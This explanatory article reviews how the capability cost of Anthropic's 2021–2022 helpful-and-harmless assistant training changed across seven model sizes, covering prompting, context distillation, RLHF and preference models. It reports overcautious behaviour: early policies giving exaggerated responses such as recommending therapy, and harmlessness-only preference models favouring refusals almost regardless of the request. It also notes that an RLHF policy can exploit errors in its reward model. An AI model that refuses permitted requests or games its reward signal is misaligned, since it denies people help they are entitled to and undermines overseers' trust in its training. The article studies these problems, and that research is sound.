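# How the capability cost of alignment training changed with model size in the 2021–2022 helpful-and-harmless assistant experiments

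## What was measured, and on which models

In 2021 and 2022, the AI company Anthropic tested whether training a language model to be a helpful and harmless assistant makes it worse at other tasks, using models of seven sizes. The smaller models mostly lost accuracy on standard tests. The two largest, with 13 billion and 52 billion parameters (the numbers in a model that training adjusts), roughly matched or beat the same models without assistant training.

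The results come from two papers. In *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (2021), Askell, Bai and colleagues compared plain models with versions that were given a set of sample conversations before every input, and with versions trained to behave as though those conversations were there. They counted a model as aligned if it was "helpful, honest, and harmless". In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), Bai, Jones and colleagues trained models on human judgements about which of two responses was better. They concentrated on helpfulness and harmlessness, and mostly let the crowdworkers who supplied the judgements decide what the two words meant.

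A size sweep repeats one experiment on models with different parameter counts. Unlike a test at a single size, it can show developers planning a larger model whether the capability lost to alignment training grows or shrinks as models get bigger.

### Taxes and bonuses

An alignment tax is the performance a model loses on capability tests because somebody prompted or trained it to behave as intended. To find it, researchers give the same test to two versions of a model, the base model (trained only to predict text) and the aligned one, and subtract:

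tax = score of the base model − score of the aligned model

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a base model answers 60% of a test's questions correctly. If the aligned version answers 55% correctly, the alignment tax is 5 percentage points. If it answers 63% correctly, the tax is −3 points, or an alignment bonus of 3 points.

Jan Leike, who co-led the alignment team at OpenAI, expressed the same definition in symbols in *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*. If a plain model performs at level Z on some capability and a more aligned model performs at a lower level Z′, the drop is a performance tax on that capability. This definition was still in use in 2026, when *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* defined the tax as the pre-trained model's score on a general set of tests minus the safety-aligned model's score. *Preference Data Selection for Mitigating the Alignment Tax in Large Language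 Models* (2026) averages scores over several benchmarks before taking the same kind of difference, which it calls catastrophic forgetting, the loss of earlier abilities during later training.

The summary chart in the 2022 study shows an average over seven tests, so the results on single tests matter too. A model that gains 6 points on one test and loses 4 on another has an average bonus of 1 point, which hides the loss.

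Leike also proposed measuring the tax as the extra computing needed, when the model is in use, to win back the lost performance, which translates more directly into money. If an aligned model matches its plain version only when it writes two answers and keeps the better one, it needs twice the computing, and the tax is 100%. Anthropic's comparisons use the simpler measure, the difference in scores.

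### Where the term came from

The phrase "alignment tax" seems to have come into use through Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher. Wiktionary's *alignment tax* entry traces the first recorded use to his August 2019 talk in San Francisco, in which he credited the idea to Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on the dangers of AI. *pop culture alignment research and taxes*, a blog essay published in the weeks after the 2022 study, also credits Yudkowsky with the idea and Christiano with popularizing it.

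Yudkowsky was concerned largely with time. In *Aligning an AGI adds significant development time* (2017), he argued that making an advanced AI safe requires extra code and testing. In the copy on the Alignment Forum, he proposes that a responsible project would take at least 50% longer than one cutting every corner, or two years longer if that is less, given the same ideas and computing resources. He compared the work to launching a space probe that nobody can repair afterwards. He did not use the word "tax" there, and it is unclear whether Christiano had this particular page in mind.

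The term "alignment tax" was broad at first, and some sources still use it broadly. LessWrong's *Alignment Tax* entry includes developer time and computing as well as lost performance. At one extreme there is no tax, so there is no reason to deploy an unaligned system, and at the other, aligning the system destroys all of its usefulness. According to LessWrong, Christiano's two remedies are to find developers and governments willing to accept the tax, or to lower it through technical work.

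Leike distinguishes the performance a model loses through alignment from the development cost of aligning it and the delay before release. Anthropic's size comparisons concern performance. On development cost, Leike roughly guessed that aligning InstructGPT, OpenAI's instruction-following version of its GPT-3 model, cost 5–20% of what GPT-3 had cost to develop, and he thought most of that effort would have been similar for a model ten times smaller or larger. If so, the same alignment work takes a smaller share of the development budget as models grow.

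*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022), the InstructGPT paper, warned that a technique with a high alignment tax "might not see adoption", since it gives people a reason to use more capable but unaligned models. Leike argued that customers who care about a capability will move to a competitor whose less aligned model does it better, and he thought even a 10% performance tax might be prohibitive. His example was OpenAI's image generator DALL·E 2, which launched with stricter safeguards than Stable Diffusion and Midjourney and was used less, though he conceded that the products differed in other ways. But this argument depends on competition, and for AI systems that do alignment research, Leike thought a tenfold or even hundredfold performance tax could be acceptable. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) raises much the same concern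 and counts the complexity of implementing a method as part of its "safety tax".

*pop culture alignment research and taxes* sets out a sceptic's case against using the term "alignment tax" for experiments like Anthropic's. The sceptic argues that training on human feedback provides no safety worth mentioning and would stop working on much more capable models, so calling its effect on capability an alignment tax is a category error. The piece calls this a fair point, but suggests that safety is partly a capability, because a system that is not safe at all is not useful either. Even if the objection is right, the measured score differences stand, but they can represent only the capability cost of making a model behave like a polite and useful assistant. Askell and colleagues also cautioned that a small cost from prompting does not mean "more intensive alignment interventions will incur no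 cost".

### From base model to assistant

A base model, or plain model, has learned to predict text. Given a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words), it assigns a probability to every possible next token. This training makes it knowledgeable but awkward to use. In an example picked out by Ouyang and colleagues, they asked GPT-3, in French, for a short story about a frog that travels back in time to ancient Greece. The model produced more story assignments instead, which is a reasonable guess about what might follow such a sentence on a web page.

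In prompting, the lightest intervention, the user or developer places text before the input and the model continues in the style of that text, with no change to its parameters. Anthropic's HHH (helpful, honest and harmless) prompt consists of fourteen conversations between a person and an assistant who is always polite, helpful and accurate. Context distillation removes the need for the prompt by further training the model to make the same predictions without the conversations as it would have made with them.

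Reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, changes the model more directly. In the 2022 study it worked roughly as follows.

1. Crowdworkers chatted with a model and, at each turn, saw two possible responses. They picked the more helpful one, or, when their task was to provoke bad behaviour, the more harmful one.
2. Anthropic trained a second model, the preference model, on these choices. It reads a conversation and a response and gives a single number, which should be higher for the better response.
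3. The language model in training, which researchers call the policy, wrote responses to a large stock of prompts. The preference model scored each response, and the training algorithm adjusted the policy to make high-scoring responses more likely.

In the third step, the preference model scores the responses instead of a person. The policy learns from these estimates of what people would choose, and it can learn to exploit errors in the estimates.

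InstructGPT's recipe began by training GPT-3 to imitate example answers written by people. Bai and colleagues skipped this stage and began RLHF from context-distilled models. Comparing one of their RLHF-trained models with its base model therefore measures the combined effect of context distillation and RLHF.

Researchers measure how far such training has moved a model by the KL divergence of its new output distribution from the original one. For each possible output, KL divergence takes the logarithm of the ratio between the new probability and the old one, then averages these logarithms using the new probabilities as weights. If a model gives "yes" and "no" a probability of 50% each before training, and 90% and 10% after, the divergence is 0.9 × ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.5), or about 0.37. It would be zero if the probabilities had not changed. The result depends on the order of comparison,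 and measuring the same change from the old distribution to the new one gives about 0.51. Anthropic used KL divergence both as the error that context distillation minimizes and as a small penalty on the reward in RLHF.

### The seven models

Bai and colleagues used models with the same specifications as those in the 2021 study. All seven are Transformers, the standard design for language models, and each is roughly four times the size of the one before.

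| Parameters | Layers | Width | Training tokens | Training compute (arithmetic operations) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13 million | 4 | 512 | 400 billion | 3.0 × 10¹⁹ |
| 42 million | 6 | 768 | 400 billion | 1.0 × 10²⁰ |
| 197 million | 10 | 1,280 | 400 billion | 4.7 × 10²⁰ |
| 810 million | 16 | 2,048 | 400 billion | 1.9 × 10²¹ |
| 2.7 billion | 24 | 3,072 | 400 billion | 6.5 × 10²¹ |
| 13 billion | 40 | 5,120 | 400 billion | 3.0 × 10²² |
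| 52 billion | 64 | 8,192 | 400 billion | 1.2 × 10²³ |

A layer is one stage of processing, and the width is the length of the list of numbers that the model carries from layer to layer for each token. Anthropic kept the width at 128 times the number of layers in every model. The parameter count is 12 × layers × width², so with these fixed proportions it grows with the cube of the number of layers, and going from 4 layers to 64 multiplies it by about 4,000. Because the proportions were fixed, no trend across model sizes can be explained by the large models having better proportions.

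The parameter counts leave out the embedding table, which turns each token into an initial list of numbers. This hardly matters for the large models, but the smallest model's table, with a vocabulary of 65,536 tokens and a width of 512, holds about 34 million numbers, more than twice the 13 million in the model's label. Both papers sometimes use the label 12B for the 13-billion-parameter model.

Every model was trained on the same amount of text from the same mixture. About 220 billion tokens came from filtered web pages and 128 billion from books found online, with less from sources such as Wikipedia and legal documents. Python code made up 10% of the total. Each model went through the data once, so the small models had far more text per parameter than the large ones.

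For the programming tests, Anthropic used base models finetuned on another 100 billion tokens of Python. The Python data had about 45 billion unique tokens, so the models went through it a little more than twice. In these tests, the plain version is the code-finetuned model before any alignment training.

### The tests

The comparisons rest on nine existing benchmarks, all of them automatically scored.

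| Test | What it asks of the model | Tax comparison |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU | Multiple-choice exam questions in 57 subjects, from school mathematics to law | 2022 |
| Lambada | Supply the last word of a passage, which requires the whole passage and not just the final sentence | 2021 and 2022 |
| HellaSwag | Pick the most plausible continuation of a short description of everyday events | 2022 |
| OpenBookQA | Elementary science questions that combine a basic fact with common knowledge | 2022 |
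| ARC-Easy | Multiple-choice science questions from school exams | 2022 |
| ARC-Challenge | The harder questions from the same collection, which simple search and word-matching programs got wrong | 2022 |
| TriviaQA | Trivia questions with short free-form answers | 2022 |
| HumanEval | Write the body of a Python function from its opening line and a description | 2021 and 2022 |
| QuixBugs | Originally, repair a short faulty program; here, write the function from scratch | 2021 |

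On HumanEval and QuixBugs, a program runs the model's code and checks whether it gives the right results. The score is typically the share of problems the model solves in a single attempt. Most questions on the multiple-choice tests have four options, so blind guessing earns about 25%. A small model that starts near that level has little accuracy to lose, so even a severe loss of ability may lower its score only slightly.

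A test can also be zero-shot, where the model is given only the question, or few-shot, where several solved examples come first. From the examples, the model can learn what sort of answer is wanted and how to format it. Neither method changes the model's parameters. The difference in results can be large for a base model, because it has not been trained to give short, direct answers to questions. Bai and colleagues ran their language tests both ways.

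## Prompted and context-distilled models against plain models

Askell and colleagues measured the HHH prompt's effect on capability by giving each model the same tests with and without it. On two programming tests, small models did worse with the prompt, while the models with 13 billion and 52 billion parameters did better. On Lambada, the prompt lowered scores slightly, with no clear dependence on model size. The 2021 study plots these results as curves without listing the scores, so the direction of each effect is clearer than its magnitude.

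### The HHH prompt

The prompt is about 4,600 words long and contains fourteen invented conversations. Two members of the team, Catherine Olsson and Jared Kaplan, wrote them before the team had built any of its own evaluations, and they did not tune the text to do well on those evaluations.

The GitHub user jareddk posted the prompt's full text as *HHH Prompt used for instilling helpful, honest behavior in language models*. It opens with a paragraph describing an assistant that is helpful, polite, honest and "humble-but-knowledgeable", but also practical and not overly cautious. In the conversations, people ask whether to salt pasta water, what a physics abstract means, and whether three weeks of tingling in one hand warrants an emergency room visit. The assistant often says it is unsure. When someone asks about the 1996 election in Bangladesh, it first recommends Google or Wikipedia, and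 offers what it remembers only after the person says they have no internet access.

Nobody in the conversations makes a harmful request, so the assistant never refuses one. In the closest case, a person demands to know whether women should stay home and be housewives. The assistant declines to give a verdict and describes the United Nations' position on women's rights instead. Prompted models still often avoided harmful behaviour, and the larger ones did better on the team's harmlessness questions.

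Only two of the conversations contain Python, which matters for the programming tests. In one, the assistant writes a working function that flattens nested dictionaries. The other is a first programming lesson whose example loop, as posted, begins with a capitalized "For", which is a syntax error.

Prompting also helped large models more. Each model continued a set of sentence openings, and an automatic toxicity detector scored the results. When the openings were toxic, prompting reduced toxicity more as model size grew, and the reduction became large only at around 12 billion parameters. The small models, which lost the most on code, therefore also had the smallest reduction in toxicity.

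*[Linkpost] A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, a forum post on the study, presents such trends as an encouraging sign that stronger models are easier to align. A commenter disagreed, arguing that people who expect alignment to be very hard would also have predicted that bigger models represent human values better, so the trend gives them no reason to change their minds.

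### Distilling the prompt into the model

Keeping a long prompt in front of every input uses computing and memory each time, and it fills much of the context window, the 8,192 tokens that these models could read at once. Fine-tuning the model on the prompt's fourteen conversations would avoid this, but it is difficult to train on so little text without damaging the model's other abilities, and a model learns something different from training on a text than from reading it.

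Askell and colleagues illustrated the difference between prompting and fine-tuning with counting. A model with the numbers 1 to 63 in its input gives a very high probability to 64 coming next. They then fine-tuned models on the same list and tested them without it in the input. With enough training, these models became very confident about counting once a sequence was under way, but they never learned that the first numbers should be 64 and 65. Fine-tuning had taught them that such lists are common without making them respond as if they had just read one.

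Let C be the prompt and X the text that follows. Prompting gives P(X|C), the model's prediction of X given C. Fine-tuning on the prompt changes P(X), the model's distribution over text in general, making texts that resemble C more likely. A model fine-tuned on the HHH prompt would therefore assign more probability to documents like the fourteen conversations, whereas a prompted model predicts the next conversation in the series.

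Context distillation trains a model to reproduce P(X|C) without seeing C. Its loss, the quantity that training tries to make small, is

L(θ) = D_KL( p₀(X|C) ‖ p_θ(X) )

Here p₀ is the original model, which reads the prompt, and p_θ is the model in training, which does not. The text X comes from a large general corpus. At each position in that text, the loss is a sum over every possible next token x:

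Σ p₀(x | C, earlier text) × ln [ p₀(x | C, earlier text) / p_θ(x | earlier text) ]

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the prompted model gives a 60% probability to "Sure" as the next word and 40% to everything else. Before training, the unprompted model gives them 10% and 90%. The loss at this position is 0.6 × ln(0.6/0.1) + 0.4 × ln(0.4/0.9), or about 0.75. If training moves the unprompted model to 50% and 50%, the loss falls to about 0.02. Because X is ordinary text and not the prompt, the model has far more than fourteen conversations to learn from, which protects it against overfitting (memorizing a small dataset).

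In practice the team worked in three steps.

1. They placed the HHH prompt, and a marker that opens a new human turn, before samples of text. Half of the samples were ordinary pretraining data. The other half came from the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange, with a label marking each answer as the assistant's. Each training sequence had room for about 1,500 tokens of this text.
2. They ran the 52-billion-parameter model over the result. For each token, they stored the 50 most probable candidates and the logarithms of their probabilities.
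3. They fine-tuned models of every size to match the stored probabilities, treating all the remaining candidates as a single 51st category.

The formula describes a model that imitates its own prompted self, but with this procedure that was literally true only at 52 billion parameters.

Distilled models performed about as well as prompted ones on many of the study's evaluations, but not all. When crowdworkers compared the two at 13 billion and 52 billion parameters, they preferred the prompted version about 53% of the time, which the team treated as weak evidence of a small loss from distillation. Distillation's advantage over fine-tuning on the prompt shrank when the team added two short conversations to the input at test time. Bai and colleagues described context distillation as "much more like simple prompting" than like training on human-written answers.

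In *On-Policy Context Distillation for Language Models*, Ye, Dong and colleagues (2026) point out that earlier context distillation trains the model on fixed texts and never on its own writing, where one mistake can lead to another. They also object to the direction of the KL divergence used as the loss, which pushes the model to give some probability to every token the teacher might produce. If the model is too small to match the teacher's predictions, the result can be vague or invented output. In their version, the model writes a response without the context, and the teacher, which is given the context, scores each token.

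### HumanEval and QuixBugs

The code-finetuned models were tested on both programming tests with and without the HHH prompt. Bai and colleagues later applied RLHF to the same kind of model.

The models picked each token at random, weighted by its probability, after two adjustments. A temperature of 0.6 raises every probability to the power 1/0.6 and rescales the results, so a token that was twice as likely as another becomes about 3.2 times as likely. A top-p of 0.95 then keeps only the smallest set of most likely tokens that covers 95% of the probability. Askell and colleagues had not optimized these settings and noted that they were not the best for solving problems at the first attempt.

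On both HumanEval and QuixBugs, the smaller models did significantly worse with the prompt and the two largest did noticeably better. The team took this as a sign that the large models could still follow ordinary English after their extra training on Python. But the two tests, as used here, are very similar, so their agreement is weaker support than agreement between unrelated tests would be.

The two conditions also differed in more than the HHH prompt. The plain models continued the function directly, while the team gave the prompted models the task as a conversation. The person asks, "Can you help me write this Python function?" They explain that they have the signature (the opening line) and the docstring (the description) but are "not sure how to write the function's body", and then paste in what they have. The assistant replies, "Sure thing, here you go!", adds, "I've tested this function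 myself so I know that it's correct", and repeats the signature and docstring. The model continues from that point, so the claim of successful testing appears before the model has written the code.

The claim that the code works could raise the score even without the fourteen conversations. In a base model's training data, code that follows such a claim may be better, on average, than code that follows nothing. If large models respond to this cue more strongly than small ones, the wording alone could produce part of the size trend. A full comparison would need four conditions, and the study reports two of them.

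| | Function header alone | Conversation with the claim of testing |
|---|---|---|
| **No HHH prompt** | Plain model's score | No result |
| **HHH prompt** | No result | Prompted model's score |

Without the two missing conditions, nobody can tell how much of the loss in small models, or the gain in large ones, came from the prompt and how much came from the conversation around the task.

Other parts of the study give mixed evidence on how much such wording matters. On TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common misconceptions, the plain models did only very slightly better without labels for the human and the assistant than with them. But those labels did not include a claim that the answer was correct. The framing had a much larger effect in the toxicity test. Models sometimes went on to write the human's next message, typically a cheerful thank-you. These invented messages lowered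 the measured toxicity more than prompting or distillation did, so the team prevented the models from writing them.

### Lambada

For Lambada, the team again turned the test into a conversation. The person asks for a story, and the assistant offers a draft, which is the test passage without its last word. This time the study also reports results for context-distilled models. Both the prompt and distillation slightly reduced performance, and the reduction did not depend significantly on model size.

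The programming tests and Lambada therefore show different trends. On HumanEval and QuixBugs, the alignment tax shrinks as models grow and becomes a bonus. On Lambada, it stays small and roughly constant, even for the largest models. Askell and colleagues concluded that the prompt may confuse smaller models but has little effect on the performance of larger ones. Both kinds of test support the conclusion about larger models, but only the programming tests support the one about smaller models.

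The forum post suggested that a constant tax matters less as models improve, because it takes away a smaller share of a higher score. A 3-point tax, for example, would remove a tenth of a score of 30% but only a twenty-fifth of a score of 75%. Measured by errors, however, the same tax matters more for the better model. It would raise the first model's error rate from 70% to 73%, an increase of about 4%, and the second model's from 25% to 28%, an increase of 12%. A user who relies on the model to be right may care more about the errors.

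The format of the passages affected Lambada scores much more than the alignment tax from the prompt did. The official dataset is in lower case, with typos and stray spaces around punctuation. Askell and colleagues compared it with a tidier version made by OpenAI and with a fill-in-the-blank version that OpenAI had used for GPT-3. They suggested that this sensitivity to format could itself count as an alignment failure, since a helpful model should not lose accuracy over spacing. They found that the HHH prompt did not reduce the sensitivity.

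Several things could explain why the tests disagree. The programming models had most recently trained only on Python, so a prompt of fourteen conversations was very different from their recent training data. HumanEval also requires a whole function, which one wrong token can break, while Lambada requires only a single word. If a model gets each of 100 tokens right with a probability of 99.5%, it completes the function correctly about 61% of the time. At 99% per token, it succeeds only about 37% of the time. A small drop in per-token accuracy that barely affects Lambada could therefore lower HumanEval scores a lot. The programming tests are also small enough for chance to affect the curves.

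More recent results for context distillation resemble those on Lambada. Ye and colleagues distilled helpful notes into three Qwen3 models and then evaluated them on IF-Eval, an unrelated test of instruction following. With the 2021-style method, scores fell slightly for all three: from 67.3% to 65.4% for the 1.7-billion-parameter model, from 82.8% to 82.3% for the 4-billion-parameter model, and from 81.3% to 80.4% for the 8-billion-parameter model. However, the notes covered a different game or subject for each model, so these figures cannot establish a trend with size.

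### Does the prompt confuse small models?

Askell and colleagues presumed that the losses on the programming tests occurred because the prompt "confused" small models, but they did not test this. They also suggested that the low alignment taxes in large models may be related to an earlier finding that larger models forget less during further training. That could apply to context distillation, but it cannot explain the losses from prompting, which does not change the model's parameters.

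More precisely, "confused" could mean that text in the input distracts small models more than large ones. *Lost in the Noise* (2026) offers some support for this. It reports tests of Qwen3 models with 0.6 billion to 32 billion parameters, with and without distracting material in the input. The larger models generally lost less accuracy. The clearest improvement came between 4 billion and 8 billion parameters, and the results at 14 billion and 32 billion were almost identical.

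But some distractions affect larger models more. In *Better and Worse with Scale*, Kukreja, Sah and colleagues (2026) studied two families of plain models, one ranging from 111 million to 13 billion parameters. They put a short text containing a wrong answer before a factual question and measured how much it raised the model's raw score for that answer. When the text was a false statement, such as a claim that the capital of Germany is Munich, the boost fell from 9.69 in the smallest model to 2.30 in the largest. When it was a random word, the boost rose from 0.82 to 1.97. The influence of true but irrelevant sentences also increased with size, by about 1.5 times over the whole range according to the fitted curve.

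Most of the HHH prompt is irrelevant to writing a Python function. Kukreja and colleagues' findings suggest that it should, if anything, influence large models more, but the reverse happened on HumanEval. The comparison is loose because they measured the influence of a single word, not success at a long task. Still, their findings make it less convincing to explain the HumanEval result by saying that small models are generally more susceptible to irrelevant text.

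The prompt's length, regardless of its content, could also have caused the loss. *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval* (2025) replaced distracting text with blank spaces and still found that accuracy fell. With 30,000 tokens of blank space, the drops in two open models ranged from 7% to 48%, depending on the task. GPT-4o and two other closed models lost less. The HHH prompt is much shorter than that, but it filled most of the 2021 models' context window. Running HumanEval with neutral text of the same length as the prompt would show how much of the small models' loss came from length.

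Ye and colleagues found another case in which small models handled a long context badly. Putting a larger model's notes into a smaller model's input lowered the smaller model's performance, although it could benefit from the same kind of knowledge through distillation. This fits the 2021 explanation fairly well, because the information was useful and the small models had trouble only when they had to read it from the input.

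Adding examples to the prompt can also hurt larger models' performance. In *An Empirical Study on the Effects of System Prompts in Instruction-Tuned Models*, Cheng and Mastropaolo (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B, which has about 20 billion parameters, on programming problems. With the simplest instructions and no examples, it solved 39.57% of the Java problems. When they added three general examples unrelated to the particular problem, it solved 14.35%. More detailed instructions raised the score with those examples to as much as 29.57%. In Python, the language of HumanEval and QuixBugs, the same kind of examples made little difference, with 20.87% solved without them and 22.17% with them. Unlike Anthropic's plain models, GPT-OSS-20B had already been trained to follow instructions.

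Distraction may explain the losses in small models, but it cannot explain the gains in large ones. A model that ignored the prompt would score the same with or without it, so the 13-billion and 52-billion-parameter models must have used something in the added text to score higher. Askell and colleagues noted, in discussing their other evaluations, that larger models learn better from their input and can more easily recognize what kind of conversation they are in. The models may have picked up the idea of a careful assistant from the fourteen conversations, or they may have responded to the claim that the code had passed its tests.

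The prompt could also change individual answers without changing the average score. If a large model lost five problems and gained five others when the prompt was added, its alignment tax would be zero. *The Illusion of Robustness* (2026) found that adding irrelevant text to test questions changed individual answers in ways that average accuracy concealed. Longer additions generally changed more answers, and text in a question-and-answer format changed the most, probably because it resembled the test. The HHH prompt is long and full of questions and answers.

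## Preference models and the conflict between training goals

Unlike the HHH prompt and context distillation, RLHF uses human judgements of a model's answers. A preference model then scores answers in place of the human judges. Bai and colleagues trained preference models at all seven sizes and found that training for harmlessness interfered with helpfulness, and vice versa, but less in the larger models.

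This interference is different from an alignment tax, which is a loss of benchmark accuracy relative to the base model. The experiments compared preference models only with one another, by how often each predicted which response a crowdworker had judged better, so they could not detect such a loss. They support the tax finding only indirectly, by suggesting that large models can learn several things at once with less interference.

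### Training a preference model

A preference model is a language model with an extra output for the score. Anthropic added a special token to mark where each response stopped and read the score at that token. Training had three stages.

1. The model learned to predict text, exactly as the base models did.
2. It learned to compare texts from public websites, using about 8.3 million pairs. Askell and colleagues called this stage preference model pre-training.
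3. It learned from the crowdworkers' comparisons.

The website data used judgements that people had already made for other reasons. Stack Exchange provided 5.8 million pairs of answers to the same question, which the team ranked by upvotes, with extra credit for an answer the questioner had accepted. Reddit provided 1.1 million pairs of comment threads that differed only in the last comment, and the one with more upvotes counted as better. Wikipedia provided 1.4 million pairs of pages from edits that undid suspected vandalism, and the restored text counted as better.

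Askell and colleagues got better results when they turned these rankings into yes-or-no questions. The model learned to score the better text higher with the label "GOOD" than with the label "BAD", and the worse text higher with "BAD". After further training on 500 pairs from a new task, these models were about 5 percentage points more accurate, on average, than models prepared on the original rankings. With 5,000 pairs, the advantage was about 2 points. The team suspected that a model has to unlearn one website's ranking before it can learn a different one. An experiment with made-up symbols supported this explanation, since models that first learned a heavily shuffled ranking were slower to learn the correct one than models with no such preparation.

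The second stage also helped large models more than small ones. With 500 pairs from the new task, it clearly improved models above about 1 billion parameters but did not appear to help smaller ones. The gain for large models shrank with 5,000 pairs, so the second stage probably explains little of the size trends in the 2022 experiments, which used tens of thousands of comparisons.

For the third stage, most of the 2022 experiments used about 96,000 helpfulness comparisons and 44,000 harmlessness comparisons, nearly all between responses from 52-billion-parameter models. In the harmlessness comparisons, crowdworkers picked the more harmful response, and the other response counted as better. The team left out comparisons where the worker expressed only the weakest preference.

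### From scores to probabilities

A single score means nothing by itself, but the difference between two scores from the same preference model gives a probability. If responses A and B to the same prompt have scores r_A and r_B, then

P(A is preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(r_B − r_A))

Suppose a preference model gives response A a score of 1.5 and response B a score of 0.5. The predicted probability that a person prefers A is 1 / (1 + e^−1), or about 73%. A difference of 2 points gives 88%, and equal scores give 50%. One point of difference corresponds to about 174 points on the Elo scale used for chess ratings.

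Training adjusts the model to make the following loss small, averaged over pairs:

loss = ln(1 + e^(r_worse − r_better))

The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the formula assigns to the crowdworker's judgement. In the example, the loss is 0.31 if the worker judged A better and 1.31 if the worker judged B better. A confident wrong prediction therefore raises the loss much more than a confident correct one lowers it.

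Bai and colleagues checked these probabilities against held-out comparisons. Preference models trained only on helpfulness data were very well calibrated, so responses given a 73% chance of being preferred were preferred about 73% of the time. Models trained on both helpfulness and harmlessness data were slightly underconfident. Calibration matters because RLHF uses the preference model's score as its reward.

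In the size sweeps, accuracy is the share of held-out pairs in which the better response gets the higher score. Guessing gives 50%.

### Helpfulness against harmlessness

In the first of two experiments on the trade-off, Bai and colleagues varied the mix of helpfulness and harmlessness data used to train preference models. The mix ranged from all helpfulness to all harmlessness in steps of 10%, with the total held at 42,000 comparisons. They then tested each model on both kinds of data.

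Preference models trained on only helpfulness or only harmlessness data scored far below 50% on the other kind. A model that had learned nothing about harmlessness would get about half of the harmlessness comparisons right, so a much lower score means that it had learned to prefer the more harmful response. This is probably because helpfulness data teach a model to favour the response that does what the person asks, and when the person wants help planning a bank robbery, that response is usually the harmful one.

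The same data still produce this pattern in newer models. Tanwar and Atanasova (2026), in *Understanding Helpfulness and Harmless Tension in Reward Models*, trained 54 preference models on Anthropic's published comparisons, some for helpfulness, some for harmlessness and some for both. The harmlessness-only models learned to prefer refusals almost regardless of the request. On XSTest, which checks whether a model tells dangerous requests from acceptable ones, they chose correctly 98.7% of the time when the right choice was to refuse, but only 5.8% of the time when it was to answer.

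In the 2022 mixture experiment, larger preference models were less sensitive to the proportions of helpfulness and harmlessness data. Bai and colleagues divided each model's accuracy by the best accuracy that its size reached with any mixture, and the larger models stayed closer to their best over a wider range of mixtures. Their average accuracy on the two goals rose steeply once the training data included some of each kind, then stayed fairly flat. Small models improved more gradually and peaked more clearly in the middle.

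The second experiment kept all the data and changed how much the harmlessness comparisons counted:

total loss = helpfulness loss + λ × harmlessness loss

The team tried λ = 1, 2, 3, 4 and 10. Raising λ from 1 to 10 reduced accuracy on helpfulness by 7.4% in the smallest model (13 million parameters) and by 1.5% in the largest (52 billion), so the smallest lost about five times as much. These figures are probably percentage points, because the study also reports them as increases in the error rate.

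Average accuracy on helpfulness and harmlessness was higher when λ, the weight on harmlessness comparisons, was 2 or 3 than when it was 1. This makes sense because the data had slightly more than two helpfulness comparisons for every harmlessness comparison, so a weight of 2 or 3 roughly balances their influence. A weight of 10 makes harmlessness dominate.

Bai and colleagues suggested that a preference model first identifies the kind of conversation and then scores the response accordingly. Large models may be better at separating reasonable requests from harmful ones, which could explain why size helps.

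In another experiment in the 2022 study, the team measured how far a prompt's internal representation in a language model lay from those of typical helpfulness prompts, and used the distance to pick out harmlessness prompts. Larger models separated the two better. In the best layers of the 52-billion-parameter model, a random harmlessness prompt was further away than a random helpfulness prompt about 85% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. But when the team trained a simple classifier on the representations with ten harmful examples, the 13-million-parameter model reached 86% and the largest reached 94%. Even the smallest model's representations therefore held much of the information needed to tell the requests apart. The smallest model's difficulty may lie more in using that information to score responses in two different ways.

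To find the source of the conflict, Tanwar and Atanasova identified the neurons (individual units in the network) that were most active on each kind of data. Nearly half were the same for both goals. These shared neurons made up less than 5% of the total but had a strong effect on the scores. Copying their activity into a model trained on both goals shifted its behaviour in opposite directions, depending on whether the activity came from a helpfulness-only or a harmlessness-only model. A larger network has more neurons to divide between the goals, which might explain the size trend. But the study used only small models, from the GPT-2 and SmolLM2 families, so it cannot show what happens at 52 billion parameters.

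Preference models trained on both helpfulness and harmlessness reportedly kept only part of what the single-goal models could do. Of the test items that at least one single-goal model got right, the combined models got 57% right on helpfulness tests and 62% on harmlessness tests. These figures probably overstate the interference between the two goals. When two single-goal models disagree about which of two responses is better, one of them must be right, so the item counts as an ability the combined model should have kept, even if the single-goal model was right for a bad reason, such as always preferring refusals.

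### The harmlessness data and the conflict

The way Anthropic collected its harmlessness data probably made the conflict worse. Crowdworkers kept choosing the more harmful response, so conversations became more harmful, and the data contained few good replies to someone who persists with a harmful request. As a result, the models learned mainly what to avoid. A flat refusal was enough to score well, and refusing is easier to learn than being helpful.

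Bai and colleagues saw the consequences in policies from an earlier stage of the project. Many of these gave the same exaggerated response to any remotely sensitive question, such as recommending therapy to a user who expressed the slightest displeasure. The team partly fixed this by using a larger share of helpfulness prompts in RLHF. For future data, they wanted workers to choose the best response, so that a model could learn to be what they called a "hostage negotiator", explaining why a request is harmful and perhaps talking the person out of it.

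Later audits found problems in the labels too. *Beyond the Safety Bundle* (2024) criticizes the dataset for failing to conceptualize harmlessness and for poor quality. *First-Order In-Context Shapley* (2026) describes an automated search that flagged about 8,500 records as contradicting similar comparisons. A language model judge confirmed a contradiction in 41% of the pairs it examined. In some of these pairs, the crowdworker had preferred a harmful instruction to a safe refusal. The judge identified the flagged record as the faulty one in 32% of cases, but it also found fault with 15% of records picked at random, so either the errors are widespread or the judge overreports them.

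Anthropic's researchers agreed with the crowdworkers only about 63% of the time. Some of this disagreement comes from mistakes. In early versions of the task, the team noticed that workers were confused about having to pick the least harmful response while trying to provoke harm, and often recorded the wrong choice. Contradictory labels could hurt small models more if those models have more trouble finding the general rule behind noisy examples, but the 2022 study did not test this.

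Better data would therefore probably reduce the conflict at every model size. Bai and colleagues still expected some of it to remain, since caution can make an assistant less useful. They also qualified their claim about size, saying the tension shrinks as models grow "at least at the level of preference models".

### Adding summarization

To test whether any second task would cause the same problem, Bai and colleagues added an existing dataset in which people had judged pairs of summaries of the same text. They rewrote each comparison as a conversation in which a person asks for a summary and the assistant supplies it. They trained preference models on the helpful-and-harmless comparisons alone, on the summary comparisons alone, and on both together.

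Large preference models trained on both summarization and assistant conversations did as well on each task as models trained on that task alone. The team concluded that the conflict between helpfulness and harmlessness is fairly unusual. Learning to refuse well often requires a model to reverse what it has learned about helpful conversation, while learning to summarize well does not.

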